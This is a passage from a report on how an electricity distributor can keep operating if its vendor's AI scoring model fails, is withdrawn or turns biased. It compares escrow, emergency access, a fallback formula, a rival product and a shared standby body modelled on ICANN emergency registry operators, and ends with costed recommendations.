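### Emergency access

Many hospitals have "break-glass" access to patient records, which lets a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency and logs the access. An operator could have similar access to a vendor's AI system, to change certain settings or thresholds agreed with the vendor in advance.

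Escrow agents sell something close to this. Grey Matter's *NCC Group*, a reseller's page, describes a service in which the vendor keeps a vault of administrator passwords for the customer's own cloud-hosted copy, and the customer gets them if the vendor fails. Letting the customer use them to deal with a bias or a bad update while the vendor is still in business would extend that service, so this use is better treated as a proposal.

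The distributor would need only a few powers. One dispatcher could restore the last approved version, since that carries little risk. Raising the weight of medical need could require two people to approve it. Each change would go into a log that neither company can edit, and the vendor would get an automatic alert. Changes would expire after 24 hours unless someone renewed them. With these powers, the dispatcher could have restored the old version herself at 2 a.m., after the vendor installed a new one by mistake at midnight.

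For faults that last longer, the contract could let the distributor bring in an independent engineer. The parties should name her in advance, have her sign a confidentiality agreement and pay her to spend two days a year with the system. Otherwise she would spend the first days of an emergency learning the system. In a 2019 review, the PRA found that some insurers' contracts covered access to a failed supplier's systems and the transfer of its staff.

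The same review noted that step-in rights, which let a customer take over part of a supplier's work, are difficult to use when several customers share a service. If 50 distributors use one running copy of the model, a change by one could alter the scores the other 49 receive. Each customer needs at least its own settings and choice of version.

Setting up the access and keeping the engineer on call might cost the distributor $20,000 in the first year. The passwords are useless if the vendor's servers are off, and a thief who gets them could do harm. If an intruder may be in the vendor's systems, the distributor should cut the link and not log in. It should also test the passwords every three months, because a vendor can easily change one and forget to update the copy in the vault.

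### A second supplier

The PRA lists back-up vendors and bringing a service back in-house among the ways to keep a cloud service going, but does not rank them. Sahil Agarwal, who runs an AI security company, told IT Brew that customers of a failed AI developer should ideally be able to switch to another "in a matter of seconds". That may be realistic for an office assistant whose maker has tested it with two language models, but not for the distributor, which would first have to adapt its switching software to a rival's scores.

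Two suppliers may also depend on the same third company. An operator can easily ask both whose model and data centre they use. In a survey commissioned by Escode (2025), nearly 80% of financial institutions had not verified that their cloud suppliers had tested exit plans for the suppliers' own critical vendors. Escode sells such plans, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

Partly connecting a rival product in advance would cost the distributor about $300,000. A much cheaper second source is a simple formula of its own:

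score = customers ÷ 100 + 5 × homes with registered medical equipment + 20 if the feeder serves a clinic

Feeder 37 has 3,300 customers. If six homes on it have breathing machines, it scores 33 + 30 = 63, while a feeder of the same size without such homes or a clinic scores 33. The formula works in a storm because it needs no meter data. It doesn't account for the weather or the time of day, so it will usually rank feeders less well than a good model. But the distributor can correct it in a minute and use it every day to flag feeders that the vendor's model ranks very differently. Building and checking it might cost $15,000.

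### A shared standby operator

Small operators could jointly fund a body that holds an escrow deposit and employs engineers for all of them. Such a body exists for internet addresses, but there seems to be none for AI in power or water.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, lets companies run address endings such as .com. ICANN's *Registry Operators* describes emergency operators that step in temporarily if such a company risks failing at any of five critical functions. Under the contract terms in Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds*, ICANN may order a takeover even if the company is not bankrupt, after four hours of downtime in a week for the service that directs users to websites, or 24 hours for some other functions. A standby contract from ICANN (2019) obliges the emergency operator to provide the services once ICANN activates it, and ICANN can later have it hand them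 to a permanent successor. Money set aside by applicants for new endings was meant to pay for this, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*.

In December 2017, ICANN announced the first takeover, of the domain ending .wed (ICANN, 2017). Sources told the trade publication Domain Incite that the lookup service for domain owners had been taken down on purpose, because the company's contract with its technical supplier had expired and downtime was the only way to meet the conditions for a takeover. If so, ICANN's rules covered technical failure but not business failure, the opposite of the gap in escrow. A body for infrastructure AI would need conditions for both.

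The arrangement also lasted longer than its name suggests. More than three years later, ICANN was still planning to look for a new operator for .wed (ICANN, *Next steps for the .WED generic top-level domain*, 2021). Domain Incite reports a later takeover of .nowruz, but that was not a hard test of the system because .nowruz had barely a dozen domains.

Emergency operators can replace each other because every registry performs the same five functions. AI products differ much more, so a shared body would work best for operators that use the same product. If the 50 distributors each paid $20,000 a year, they would have $1 million a year for a tested deposit, a working copy and perhaps four engineers. Financial firms already do parts of this. The PRA lets them audit a common supplier together, and it has praised insurers that planned to act jointly if a shared supplier failed.

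The drawback is that all 50 distributors would need help on the same day. If each engineer can connect one distributor a week, the last distributor will wait about 13 weeks, but its fallback lasts only 30 days.

### Choosing within $100,000

Suppose the distributor can spend $100,000 in the first year, two-thirds of what it pays for the scores. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists prices from $599 a month, or $7,188 a year, with rebuild tests extra. With $15,000 for a trial rebuild, escrow comes to about $22,000. The other costs are invented. In the table, "slow degradation" means scores that get gradually worse without any single failure.

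| Arrangement | First-year cost | Bias | Attack | Withdrawal | Slow degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with a trial rebuild | $22,000 | Little help | A clean older copy, if the vendor agrees | Good after a bankruptcy, doubtful after a government order | Little help without a wider release condition |
| On-site copy | $80,000 | Helps only with code and permission to change it | Good if the copy is older than the attack | Good | Protects against bad updates, but the copy ages |
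| Emergency access | $20,000 | Helps if a setting can reduce it | Unsafe to use | No help | Return to an earlier version |
| Rival product, partly connected | $300,000 | May reveal it, or share it | Good, once connected | A replacement 120 days sooner | Good, once connected |
| Own simple formula | $15,000 | May reveal it, and offers a crude substitute | Good | Crude substitute | May reveal it |
| Shared body (proposal) | $20,000 | Joint tests and pressure on the vendor | Shared engineers, with a queue | Shared copy, with a queue | Joint tests |
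| 120 more days of fallback | $40,000 | Gives time for a repair | Good | Good for 150 days in total | Gives time to replace the product |

The rival product exceeds the budget and would be hard to justify anyway. With ten shortage evenings a year, the distributor should expect about seven while it spends 270 days replacing the scoring system. If using the rotation list causes $100,000 more harm per evening than using good scores, losing the scores would cost about $700,000. At a 5% yearly chance of sudden withdrawal, the expected loss is $35,000 a year, well below the price of the rival product and even of the on-site copy. A hospital that would have to fall back on scarce radiologists may have enough at stake to buy the on-site copy first.

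The distributor should choose the longer fallback, the formula, escrow and emergency access, which together cost $97,000. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the released model could be running after 90 days, before the 150-day fallback ends. If a dispute holds up the release, the distributor is exposed for the last 120 days of the replacement, but it still has its formula. Bias remains the weakest point because only the vendor can properly remove it, although the formula can reveal it and a setting may reduce it.

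If the board approves only $60,000, the distributor should keep the longer fallback and the formula, which together cost $55,000, because neither needs anything from the vendor.
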